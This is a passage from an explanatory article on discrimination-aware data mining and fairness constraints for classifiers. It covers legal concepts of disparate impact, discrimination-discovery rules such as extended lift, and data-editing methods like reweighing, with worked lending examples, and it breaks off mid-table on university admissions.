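# Discrimination-aware data mining and fairness constraints on classifiers, from discriminatory rules to disparate mistreatment

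## Classifiers, protected groups and the legal idea of discrimination

Discrimination-aware data mining is a branch of computer science that looks for discrimination in records of past decisions and tries to keep it out of future ones. It mainly studies classifiers, programs that use patterns in data about earlier people to sort new people into two classes, such as loan applicants to approve and those to refuse. If past decisions disadvantaged women or a racial minority, a classifier that imitates those decisions well will do the same, even if nobody intends it. Since 2008, researchers have developed methods that detect discriminatory patterns, edit the data or the model, or impose fairness constraints, which are mathematical conditions that a classifier must satisfy during training.

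This work takes its terms from both statistics and anti-discrimination law. The two sets of terms do not match exactly, which causes much of the later dispute.

### How a classifier learns

Suppose a bank keeps a record of each past borrower. The record lists features, such as income and the number of missed payments, and a label, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. The textbook chapter *Classification*, from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, treats the population as a probability distribution over pairs (X, Y) of features and true labels. A classifier is a function f that takes a new person's features and returns a guess Ŷ = f(X) of their unknown label.

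Most classifiers make that guess by computing a score and approving everyone whose score exceeds a threshold. The ideal score is r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share of people with features x who would repay. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank *a* and losing a good customer costs it *b*. Approving a person with score r then has an expected cost of (1 − r)a, and refusing has an expected cost of rb, so the bank minimizes its expected cost by approving whenever r > a/(a + b). Equal costs give a threshold of 1/2, which also minimizes the number of errors. If a bad loan costs four times as much as a lost customer, the threshold rises to 0.8.

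Banks don't know r(x) exactly, so they have to estimate it from their records. Logistic regression, a common choice in this literature, gives each feature a weight, adds the weighted features into a number s, and converts s into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). For example, s might be −2 + 0.5 × income − missed payments, with income in tens of thousands of dollars. An applicant who earns $60,000 and has missed no payments then gets s = 1 and a score of 0.73. With two missed payments, the same applicant gets s = −1 and a score of 0.27. The score is exactly 1/2 where s = 0, and on a chart of income against missed payments those points form a straight line that starts at $40,000 and climbs by $20,000 with each missed payment. This line, called the decision boundary, separates the people the classifier approves from those it refuses. A person's s is proportional to their signed distance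 from the line, which is positive on the approved side and negative on the other. Several fairness methods use this distance instead of the decisions themselves, which are mathematically awkward to handle.

Training an algorithm means choosing the weights that minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels on file. Logistic regression uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A borrower who repaid adds 0.31 to the loss if the score was 0.73, and 1.31 if it was 0.27. The number of errors is harder to minimize because it stays the same while the boundary moves through empty space and jumps when the boundary crosses a person, so it gives an algorithm little information about how to adjust the weights. The logarithmic loss is smooth and convex, which means that it is shaped like a bowl and has no local minimum that isn't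 also a global one. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* that an algorithm can find the global minimum of a convex loss efficiently. A fairness condition can easily destroy convexity, and much of the ingenuity in the later methods goes into preserving it.

Researchers choose a model's weights on a training set and measure its performance on a separate test set, because a model can fit the peculiarities of the records it learned from. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of people whom the classifier labels correctly, but it can mislead. *Classification* gives the example of a program that predicts that no one will have a fatal traffic accident in the coming year, which will nearly always be right but is worthless for assessing risk.

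A classifier's accuracy is also only as meaningful as the labels it is measured against. Whether a loan was approved, unlike whether it was repaid, is evidence about the loan officer as well as the applicant. When the labels are past human decisions, a highly accurate classifier reproduces those decisions, including any prejudice in them. For such data, *Fairness Constraints* (Zafar, Valera and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the labels may be biased but still carry some information about the true labels, since otherwise there would be nothing worth learning. Repayment records are also incomplete, because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

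### Protected attributes

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups compared when assessing discrimination. Many papers call it the sensitive attribute and write it as z, usually with the values 0 and 1 for two groups. Race and sex can be combined into a single attribute with one value for each combination, but this does not by itself capture the particular disadvantages of people who belong to several protected groups.

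Deleting the protected attribute z from the data does not prevent a classifier from discriminating, because the remaining features can be used to predict z. Each ordinary feature carries a little information about z, as visits to pinterest.com once did about being female in the United States, and many such features together allow an accurate guess. An algorithm that would have relied on z therefore uses other features instead and learns essentially the same classifier. For example, it may use neighbourhood in place of race, which the literature calls redlining.

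### Discrimination in law

Computer scientists borrowed their legal concepts of discrimination mostly from Title VII, the part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 that governs employment. Disparate treatment under Title VII is discrimination in the everyday sense, in which an employer turns somebody down because of race or sex, and motive is central to it. Disparate impact requires no proof of motive and goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel that criticizes how federal agencies have applied the doctrine, recounts the case. The company required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, neither had a significant relation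 to success in the job, and the lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company because Title VII also covers practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact; a statistical imbalance in the workforce as a whole is not enough. The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

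The employer can answer with the business-necessity defence, which case law and federal guidelines accept where a practice's results predict future performance at work. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, observe that the purpose of data mining is to find such statistical relationships. An employer with an accurate classifier may therefore already have a defence. They conclude that the legal meanings of discrimination and fairness would need re-examining.

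The statute gives no figure for how large a disparity must be. The best-known figure comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC now plans to rescind the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), though the statutory doctrine would remain. Under the guidelines' 80 percent rule, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The rule has exceptions in both directions. If 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women pass a test, the ratio is 0.6, but one more successful woman would raise it to 0.8, and the agencies may disregard a gap that rests on such small numbers. If 40 percent of ten thousand men and 34 percent of ten thousand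 women pass, the ratio is 0.85, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, and it may count as adverse impact if it also matters in practice.

Computer scientists mostly kept the ratio but dropped the qualifications, turning a rule of thumb for deciding which hiring procedures deserve a closer look into a target for optimization. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar and colleagues generalize the ratio to a "p% rule", which requires the lower group's rate of positive decisions to be at least p% of the higher group's.

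Avoiding disparate treatment and avoiding disparate impact can also conflict. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters outperformed the others, because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a suit. Designers of fair classifiers face the same conflict, since a program that uses each applicant's race to equalize outcomes removes disparate impact by committing disparate treatment, at least on the technical definitions.

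European Union law makes a similar distinction under different names. Under the Racial Equality Directive of 2000, direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral criterion or practice would put people of some racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. This exception is roughly equivalent to business necessity in American law. The European and American categories correspond only loosely, however, because a European claimant need not prove a motive even for direct discrimination, and the directive has no equivalent of the 80 percent rule.

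The formal definitions capture much less than the legal concepts. For a classifier with output ŷ, Zafar and colleagues define the absence of disparate treatment as P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x), which means that learning a person's group does not change the decision once the other features are known. They define the absence of disparate impact as equal rates of positive decisions, P(ŷ = 1 | z = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = 1), and the p% rule relaxes this equality. The first formula does not include motive, so an employer who deliberately uses postcode as a proxy for race satisfies it. The second omits causation, justification and the search for alternatives, which are most of what the parties to a disparate-impact case argue about. Xiang and Raji (2019) go further in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, arguing that the technical definitions often rest on misunderstandings of the legal concepts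 behind them. That seems right as a criticism of the vocabulary. The formulas may still measure something useful, but satisfying them does not by itself make a classifier comply with the law.

### Counting decisions and errors

Neither formula depends on whether the decisions were correct. To bring that in, one needs the confusion matrix, a table that crosses the true label with the decision:

| | Approved | Refused |
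|---|---|---|
| Would repay | true positive | false negative |
| Would not repay | false positive | true negative |

"Positive" refers only to the class that the program predicts, not to whether the outcome is good for the person. A positive can mean approval for a loan or, in a pretrial risk assessment, jail.

The base rate is the share of the whole group whose true label is positive, here the people who would repay. The decision rate is the share of the whole group that receives the positive decision, rightly or wrongly. The error rates use only part of the group as their denominator. The false positive rate is the share approved among those who would not repay, and the false negative rate is the share refused among those who would. The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the false discovery rate, which is the share of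 approved people who fail to repay.

A single identity ties these rates together:

decision rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Which error deserves more attention depends on the setting. In pretrial decisions, a false positive may put an innocent person in jail, while in lending, a false negative denies credit to someone who would have repaid it. Zafar and colleagues call unequal error rates across groups "disparate mistreatment".

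### An example with 200 applicants

Imagine a lender with 200 applicants in two groups of 100. In group 1, 60 people would repay a loan; in group 2, 30 would. The lender's classifier is decent but imperfect. Its true and false positive rates are 0.9 and 0.2 in group 1, and 0.7 and 0.1 in group 2. The rates translate into people as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 21 |
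| Would repay, refused | 6 | 9 |
| Would not repay, approved | 8 | 7 |
| Would not repay, refused | 32 | 63 |
| Total approved | 62 | 28 |

The classifier makes 14 errors in group 1 and 16 in group 2, a total of 30 errors among 200 people, so its accuracy is 85 percent. It approves 62 percent of one group and 28 percent of the other. The ratio of these rates, 28/62, is about 0.45, far below the 0.8 that the 80 percent rule requires.

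## Finding discriminatory rules in past decisions

The approval ratio of 0.45 in the 200-applicant example is easy to find, because it takes only a comparison of two totals. Other disparities appear only in a small subset of the records. Women as a whole might get loans as often as men do, while older women who want to buy a car almost never get one. An investigator can check for this with ordinary statistics, but only after suspecting it, and there are millions of possible combinations of sex, age, loan purpose and other attributes. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) formulated this search as a computing problem in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, and Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010) gave a full account of it in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*. Their program takes a file of past decisions and a list of groups to protect, and looks for every subset of the records in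 which one of those groups fared disproportionately badly.

### Rules as descriptions of records

The method treats each record as a set of items. An item is an attribute together with a value, such as "purpose = used car"; numerical attributes such as age first have to be cut into ranges. An itemset is any collection of items, and it picks out the people whose records contain all of them. A classification rule, X → C, links an itemset X to a class C, such as "refused". The rule's support is the share of all records that contain both X and C. Its confidence is the share of the records containing X that also contain C:

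conf(X → C) = supp(X, C) / supp(X)

The lender with 200 applicants refused 72 of the 100 people in group 2, so the rule "group 2 → refused" has a support of 72/200 = 0.36 and a confidence of 0.72. The rule only summarizes the lender's past decisions, whether or not anyone there ever followed it.

Before the search, an analyst lists the itemsets that might identify victims of discrimination, which Ruggieri and colleagues call potentially discriminatory. The list includes combinations of attributes as well as single ones, because people may suffer for a combination of traits and not for any one of them. Ruggieri and colleagues give the example of the superstition about black cats, which doesn't apply to cats in general or to black things in general. Likewise, a bank might treat women fairly and old people fairly but turn away old women. If two itemsets are on the list, their combination must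 be too, so any premise splits in exactly one way into a potentially discriminatory part A and a remainder B, called the context.

### Extended lift and α-protection

A high refusal rate for a protected group means little if the bank refuses nearly everyone. The method therefore compares the rule with its base rule, the same rule without the protected group. The result is the extended lift:

elift(A, B → C) = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

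Suppose 25 percent of a bank's customers in New York are in its bad credit class, but 75 percent of its Black customers there are. The context B is New York, and the extended lift is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The analyst chooses a threshold α, and a rule is α-protective if its lift is below α and α-discriminatory otherwise. The New York rule is therefore discriminatory at α = 3. Ruggieri and colleagues intend α to mark the boundary between lawful and unlawful treatment, but neither Title VII nor the European directive specifies a value for it.

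For the lender with 200 applicants, the context is empty, so the base rule covers everyone. The lender refused 110 people, or 55 percent, so the lift of "group 2 → refused" is 0.72/0.55, about 1.31. The disparity looks smaller by this measure than by the approval ratio of 0.45, partly because the overall refusal rate in the denominator includes group 2. Group 2's refusal rate is 1.89 times group 1's rate of 0.38.

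The group's size matters for the same reason. Extended lift also equals the group's share of the people refused divided by its share of the context, here (72/110)/(100/200). A share can't exceed 1, so a group that makes up half the context can never have a lift above 2, however badly the bank treats it, while a group that makes up 1 percent could have a lift of 100. Using a single α for all groups is therefore much more lenient towards discrimination against large ones.

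Other ratios avoid this problem but rank the rules differently. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, compared several of them on credit records. They associate the ratio of refusal rates with the case law of the EU Court of Justice and the ratio of approval rates with American courts. Both ratios always show the same group as worse off, but their lists of the 1,000 most extreme rules differed. Among the four measures that compare one group with the other, these two had the least overlap of any pair examined. The American list left out a rule under which the protected group's refusal rate was 7.8 times the other group's. An investigator who had time to examine only the top of a list would therefore pursue different cases depending on the ratio.

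### Why a two-valued class needs a stronger test

Even with a single measure, the verdict can depend on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Ruggieri and colleagues found an example in German Credit, a public file of 1,000 borrowers from a bank in southern Germany, each in a good or a bad credit class. The context is people who wanted a loan for a used car and had no checking account, and the protected group is women who were not single:

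| Class | Confidence for the women | Confidence in the context | Extended lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.846 | 0.963 | 0.88 |
| Bad | 0.154 | 0.037 | 4.15 |

Both rows describe the same 13 people, 11 with good credit and 2 with bad. At α = 3, the rule about good credit is α-protective and the rule about bad credit is not, because a small drop in a very common outcome means a large proportional rise in its rare opposite. A program that ignores rules with support below 1 percent would also return only the good-credit rule, which looks harmless, because the bad-credit rule is supported by only two people in a thousand.

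The program doesn't need to find the second rule separately, because the two rules' confidences add up to 1 when there are only two classes. If γ is the confidence of the first rule and δ is the confidence of its base rule, the lift for the opposite class is (1 − γ)/(1 − δ). A rule is *strongly* α-protective only if γ/δ and (1 − γ)/(1 − δ) are both below α, where α is at least 1.

### Searching the German credit records

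For the German experiments, the analysts' list contained non-single women, people over 52, foreign workers, and people who were unemployed or were unskilled non-residents. A standard algorithm first finds all frequent itemsets, those whose support exceeds a chosen minimum. The program turns each frequent itemset that includes a class into a rule, computes the rule's confidence from the supports already found, and sorts the rules into two groups by whether their premises contain anything on the list. For each potentially discriminatory rule, it then finds the base rule in the other group, divides the first rule's confidence by the base rule's, and compares the result with α.

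The program runs quickly but produces a very large number of rules. With a minimum support of 1 percent, or 10 people, it extracted and checked 1.45 million potentially discriminatory rules from the 1,000 records in under a minute on an ordinary computer. Lowering the minimum to 0.3 percent, or 3 people, raised the number of rules to 20 million and the running time to about 11 minutes.

Some of these rules look damning but rest on few people. About 16.5 percent of people who borrowed to buy a used car were in the bad class, compared with all of the non-single women over 52 among them, which gives a lift of 6.06. The support of 0.003 means there were only three such women. In the other examples that Ruggieri and colleagues print, a rule with a lift of 2.39 rests on 11 people in the bad class, one with a lift of 3.6 on five, and one with a lift of 9 on two.

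The lift of 9 comes from a group of 18 borrowers with large savings who had been in their jobs for one to four years. Two of them were in the bad class, and those two were the only ones over 52. The base confidence is 2/18 and the confidence for older people is 1, so the ratio is 9. Two people can be chosen from 18 in 153 ways, so if bad credit were unrelated to age, the chance that the two bad borrowers would be exactly the two over 52 is 1 in 153, or 0.65 percent. If an investigator had named this group in advance, the result would pass the usual test of statistical significance, which allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

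But the program picked this group out of millions of candidates because its lift was high. If a million rules each had a 1 in 153 chance of looking this extreme by luck, about 6,500 of them would. The real number is hard to calculate, because the rules overlap heavily and many cover too few people to produce a result that unlikely. Still, a lift of 9 on its own is almost worthless as evidence.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, addressed the problem of small samples by adding significance tests for the difference between proportions. The tests remove rules based on very few people, but a test designed for one hypothesis still produces many false alarms when a program applies it to millions. Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013), in *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, instead used data mining to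 find contexts of possible gender bias and regression to test whether they were significant. The safest way to separate the two steps is to test each suspicious rule on records that weren't used to find it, although a file of 1,000 borrowers leaves few records to set aside.

A real difference may also have a legitimate explanation. Extended lift holds constant only the items in B. If older people buying used cars also tended to ask for longer loans, that might account for their higher rate of bad credit. The analyst can check by adding "long loan" to the context and recalculating, but every added condition shrinks the group, and the group of three women is already too small for another. *Causal inference for social discrimination reasoning* (2020) criticizes discrimination discovery for relying largely on correlations that ignore such confounding factors. It proposes propensity scores, which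 estimate how likely each person is to belong to the protected group, given their other features. An analyst can then compare people with similar scores instead of matching them on every feature.

The Pisa researchers treat the highest-ranked rules as only *prima facie* evidence, which an analyst must screen by hand for legal relevance. In an American disparate-impact case, such a rule could at most support the plaintiff's first step, because it doesn't identify the practice that caused the disparity.

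### What the German records really contain

A more basic problem with the experiments came to light years later. Ruggieri and colleagues interpreted the good and bad classes as the bank's decisions to grant or refuse credit. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data used in this field, the file covers only people who received loans between 1973 and 1975, and the class records whether they paid their instalments on time. The lift of 6.06 therefore describes a difference in repayment and cannot directly show prejudice by loan officers.

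The file also doesn't identify women. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the data, single men and non-single women share one code, so the three "women" who bought used cars may have included single men. The algorithm and the definitions don't depend on any of this, and the experiments still fairly demonstrate how the search behaves, but the printed rules have no value as findings about discrimination at a German bank.

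### Discrimination hidden behind other features

The records so far have included the protected attribute, but often it is missing, for example because a bank never collected its customers' race or has deleted it. In 2008, Pedreschi and colleagues proved a theorem for calculating how much discrimination an investigator can establish with background knowledge, such as a census, that links the remaining features to the missing attribute.

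Let D be an apparently innocent itemset, such as a neighbourhood. The records give the confidence γ of the rule D, B → C and the confidence δ of the base rule B → C. The background knowledge supplies two lower bounds: in context B, at least a share β₁ of the protected group A has the feature D, and at least a share β₂ of the people with D belong to A. Then

conf(A, B → C) ≥ (β₁/β₂) × (β₂ + γ − 1)

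If the right-hand side is positive, dividing it by δ gives a lower bound for the extended lift.

In a redlining example from Ruggieri and colleagues, 25 percent of people in New York as a whole are in the bad credit class, but in one neighbourhood 95 percent are. According to the census, 80 percent of that neighbourhood's residents are Black. Of every 100 residents, only 5 are outside the bad class. Even if all 5 are Black, 75 of the 80 Black residents are in it, so the confidence for Black residents is at least 75/80 = 0.9375. Compared with the city's 0.25, this is a lift of at least 3.75. In the formula, γ is 0.95, δ is 0.25 and β₂ is 0.8. β₁ is 1 because the protected group is defined as Black people who live in this neighbourhood.

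The bound is valid, but it proves something narrower than the word "redlining" suggests. It compares Black residents of the neighbourhood with the average New Yorker, not with their neighbours. In the calculation's worst case, all 20 non-Black residents were also in the bad class, a higher rate than among the Black residents. The harm to Black people comes from the bank's treatment of the neighbourhood, which is what the law on indirect discrimination is about. Whether the bank had a good reason for that treatment is a separate question.

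The bound also does not extend to Black New Yorkers in general. If a quarter of them lived in this neighbourhood, β₁ would be 0.25 and the guaranteed confidence would fall to about 0.23, which is below the city's average and so would not prove discrimination.

To see how tight the bound can be, Ruggieri and colleagues deleted the potentially discriminatory items from the German records and then tried to infer what they had deleted. They chose a context of borrowers with a critical credit history or credit elsewhere, little in savings, no checking account and several years at the same address. Only 2.7 percent of these people were in the bad class, but 16.7 percent of those aged 30 or under were. As background knowledge, they supposed that at least 95 percent of the young people in this context were in the category labelled non-single women, and that at least 70 percent of that category were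 young. The theorem gives

(0.7/0.95) × (0.95 + 0.167 − 1) = 0.086

and 0.086/0.027 is a lift of at least 3.19. The true value, from the complete records, was 3.37.

The second condition is easy to overlook. If nearly all the women in the context had been over 30, the high rate among young people would have affected hardly any of them and would have been no evidence of a burden on women.

Such close agreement depends on unusually good background knowledge. Lowering β₁ by 5 percent, to 0.665, reduces the bound only to 3.03, but lowering β₂ from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces it to 1.93. The formula subtracts from β₂ the share of people with feature D who escaped the bad class, which here is 83.3 percent of the young people. That leaves 11.7 points when β₂ is 0.95, but only 6.7 when it is 0.90.

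The search as a whole has the same dependence. With a minimum support of 0.3 percent, the program could infer 390 strongly 4-discriminatory rules, but it took its background knowledge from the complete German file, which gave it millions of perfectly accurate facts. When the researchers allowed only background facts with at most three items in their premises, the strongest inference was a pair of rules with a lift of 2.45. They expect a real investigator to have a few thousand such facts. An investigator can therefore use a census to identify a segregated neighbourhood, but is unlikely to find discrimination in a narrow context that way.

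A second theorem covers attributes with two values, where the records show how one group fared and the analyst wants to know about the other. Suppose that 90 percent of the people in a context have good credit, that all the native workers do, and that half the people are foreign workers. Then 80 percent of the foreign workers must have good credit, since the average of 100 and 80 is 90. Their rate of bad credit is 20 percent, twice the overall rate of 10 percent, which gives a lift of 2. If the analyst knows only that the foreign share lies between 49.5 and 50.5 percent, the guaranteed lift drops to 1.62.

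The arithmetic is correct, but the example comes from the German file. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* reports that the code for foreign workers in that file is reversed, so native workers had the higher rate of bad credit.

### Comparing each applicant with similar people

Rules compare groups within a context, and everyone in the context counts equally, however different they are in other respects. An alternative is to start with one refused applicant and look for people like her. Investigators have long done something similar in person, using situation testing. They send out pairs of applicants who differ only in, say, ethnicity and record whether both are treated the same. *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) adapted the idea to records of past decisions.

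For each applicant from the protected group, the method finds the most similar applicants in her own group and the most similar ones outside it, then compares the decisions the two sets received. Suppose a bank refused a loan to a woman, to 7 of the 10 women most like her, and to only 2 of the 10 men most like her. If that gap of 50 percentage points is large enough to count as a significant difference in treatment, the method labels her a victim of discrimination. After labelling everyone this way, the analyst trains a classifier to predict the label, which produces a description of the kinds of people the bank discriminated against.

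This partly accounts for legitimate explanations, since the men in the comparison resemble the woman in income, savings and any other features the analyst includes. But the analyst has to decide which features make two people similar and how much weight to give each one. Features that the analyst leaves out, or that the bank never recorded, can still explain the gap. Small neighbourhoods raise the same statistical concerns as small contexts.

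If women earn less because of discrimination elsewhere, a man with the same income as a female applicant may not be the right comparison, because she would probably have earned more had she been a man. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) use a causal model to estimate how her other features would have differed, then compare her treatment with that of men who resemble this hypothetical version of her. In two classification scenarios, their method found more cases of discrimination than standard situation testing did. The higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, because the method relies on the causal model being right.

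### From detection to prevention

Ruggieri and colleagues distinguish discovering discrimination in past decisions from preventing it in a new classifier. An analyst can run the discovery program on a classifier's decisions just as well as on a loan officer's, but using a list of discriminatory rules to build a classifier that doesn't discriminate is much harder.

One reason is that a classifier can discriminate even if nobody did so in the past. Ruggieri and colleagues also studied 827 records from another bank, whose labels openly recorded whether clients had repaid. Among people with loans of about three years in districts with high crime and unemployment, 6 percent had trouble repaying. In those of the districts that had at most two cities, 25 percent did. A bank might reasonably conclude that it should stop lending there. But every client in this smaller group was over 56, and 80 percent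 of the older clients in the context belonged to it. By the theorem, older clients had trouble at least 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent of the time, or about 3.3 times the average. (The article gives 4.2, which would require all the older clients in the context to live in those districts.)

These records contain no past decision to condemn, but a lending policy built on them would shut out older people, including the majority who would repay, without mentioning age. Economists call this statistical discrimination, in which the decision-maker judges people by their group's average out of calculation rather than dislike. Field experiments suggest that it can be profitable even where it is illegal, so a bank's own interests won't necessarily prevent it.

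Another reason is that knowing which rules are discriminatory isn't enough to determine how to change them. In 2009, Pedreschi and colleagues proposed correcting the confidence of discriminatory rules in classifiers made of explicit rules, and tried this on CPAR, an algorithm that learns such rules from data. At α = 2, for example, the confidence of the New York rule for Black customers would have to drop from 0.75 to below 0.5. Logistic regression, however, has no list of rules to correct. Even in a rule-based classifier, one person falls under many rules, and changing the prediction for a narrow group also changes the averages in every broader context that contains it.

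Luong and colleagues suggested reversing the past decisions that situation testing has labelled as discriminatory, then training an ordinary classifier on the corrected records. This was an early method of altering training data. It requires the analyst to trust each label, although a comparison with a few similar applicants may be weak evidence about any one person.

Full α-protection requires that no listed group fare much worse than average in any context. This would impose millions of conditions on a classifier, many of them estimated from only a handful of people. With an empty context, which covers everyone, α-protection limits only each group's overall decision rate. That limit is far easier to estimate and build into training, but a bank could meet it by approving equal shares of men and women while refusing every older woman who applies for a car loan.

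## Changing the training data or the model to equalize decision rates

A limit on each group's overall decision rate is crude, but it gives the designer of a classifier a single number to control. From 2009 onward, Faisal Kamiran, Toon Calders and several colleagues built some of the first prevention methods around it. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2012) define a classifier's discrimination score as the favoured group's decision rate minus the other group's. The score for training data is the favoured group's share of positive labels minus the other group's. In the 200-applicant example, the labels score 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points and the lender's classifier scores 62 − 28 = 34.

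A score of zero means the groups have equal decision rates, but a low score can occur alongside a large relative disparity when approvals are rare. Approval rates of 3 and 1 percent differ by only 2 points, but their ratio is 0.33, far below the 0.8 threshold of the 80 percent rule.

### Relabelling, reweighing and resampling

The most direct plan is to remove the gap from the training labels and then train an ordinary classifier on the edited file. Massaging does this by changing labels. The analyst first trains a classifier on the original records and uses it to score everyone in them. Among people in the disadvantaged group with negative labels, those with the highest scores get positive labels instead. An equal number of people in the favoured group, those with the lowest scores among the positives, get negative ones. The number of pairs needed to bring the score to zero is

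M = score × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. For the 200 applicants, M = 0.30 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15. Fifteen defaulters in group 2 become repayers on paper and 15 repayers in group 1 become defaulters. Each group then has 45 repayers, and the total is still 90.

Relabelling the cases nearest the decision boundary disturbs the classifier least. It also fits a theory that bias changes the outcome for borderline candidates but not for very strong or very weak ones. The theory makes sense when the labels are past decisions. However, the labels of the 200 applicants show who would repay, so massaging them would make 30 labels false.

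Reweighing keeps every label and instead makes some records count more than others:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the actual share. For repayers in group 1, the weight is 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.3 = 0.75. The full set is:

| | People | Weight | Weighted total |
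|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, would repay | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| Group 1, would not repay | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| Group 2, would repay | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| Group 2, would not repay | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies each person's contribution to the loss by that person's weight, so a bad score for a repayer in group 2 adds twice as much to the loss as the same score for a repayer in group 1.

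If a learning algorithm can't use weights, the analyst can instead copy and delete records until the four categories have the sizes in the last column. Uniform sampling chooses the records at random, while preferential sampling chooses those nearest the decision boundary. In the example, preferential sampling deletes the 15 lowest-scoring repayers in group 1 and duplicates 15 borderline defaulters. In group 2, it deletes the 15 highest-scoring defaulters and duplicates 15 borderline repayers.

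Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on Census Income, also called Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 people labelled by whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The labels have a score of 19.45 points in favour of men. An ordinary decision tree scored 16.48, and 16.65 when sex was deleted from its training data. Preferential sampling reduced the score to 3.32 and lowered accuracy on unedited test records from 86.05 to 84.3 percent. That loss is small, but predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 76 percent of the time.

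When base rates differ, some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a classifier predicts every label correctly, closing the gap between the groups' approval rates without changing the total number of approvals lowers accuracy by at least 2 × (share of group 1) × (share of group 2) × gap. For the 200 applicants, this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30, or 15 percentage points. An imperfect classifier can lose less because closing the gap corrects some of its mistakes.

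Lost accuracy matters less when the labels are biased past decisions. But the Census Income labels are people's actual incomes, so they do not reflect the prejudice of a loan officer or recruiter, although discrimination may well have affected the incomes themselves. In *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) imagine a bank that offers a promotion to people with high predicted incomes and must offer it to men and women at equal rates. To equalize the rates, the bank must accept less accurate predictions of who actually has a high income.

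### Why balanced data can produce an unbalanced classifier

Suppose the lender knows only whether each applicant has a steady job, and it approved exactly those who do, 62 people in group 1 and 28 in group 2. In the original records, 83 percent of people with steady jobs repay, compared with 14 percent of the others. After reweighing, the figures are 81 and 16 percent. A classifier trained on the reweighed data still approves everyone with a steady job and nobody else, so the gap in approval rates is still 34 points. Massaging and preferential sampling would not change the decisions either.

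All three edits make group membership useless for predicting the label, but a steady job still predicts it, and people in group 1 still have steady jobs more often. A classifier with many features can shift its boundary in more ways, which is why the edits had a large effect on Census Income.

The effect also depends on the learning algorithm. Kamiran and Calders massaged the data and then trained nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give each person the majority label among the k most similar records. As k rose from 1 to 19, accuracy and discrimination both increased. An altered label can decide the outcome when k is 1, but the other neighbours easily outvote it when k is 19. Kamiran and colleagues accept that editing the data does not guarantee anything about the final classifier, but the approach works with any learning algorithm.

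*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) added known biases to artificial data and found that reweighing improved fairness in most cases, though not substantially. Predictive performance fell in every scenario where the classifiers learned from a fixed dataset. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods on synthetic records generated under a privacy guarantee and found that reweighing was the most stable and predictable of three ways to edit data.

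*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports a more troubling result from simulated data without any social bias. Reweighing raised the rate of positive predictions for the group with the lower base rate and reduced its false negatives. It also led the classifiers to underestimate the other group, to a degree that depended on the groups' sizes and base rates. This is unsurprising because reweighing treats any difference in base rates as an error to correct. If the difference is real, the weight of 0.75 on group 1's repayers reduces the influence of accurate evidence in their favour.

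### Gaps that have a legitimate explanation

Equal decision rates may also be the wrong goal when the groups differ in some respect that ought to affect the decision. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, imagine a university that receives 1,000 applications from women and 1,000 from men:

| | Medicine | Computer science | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: applicants | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
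| Women: share admitted | 15% | 35% | 19% |
| Men: applicants | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Men: share admitted | 25% | 45% | 41% |

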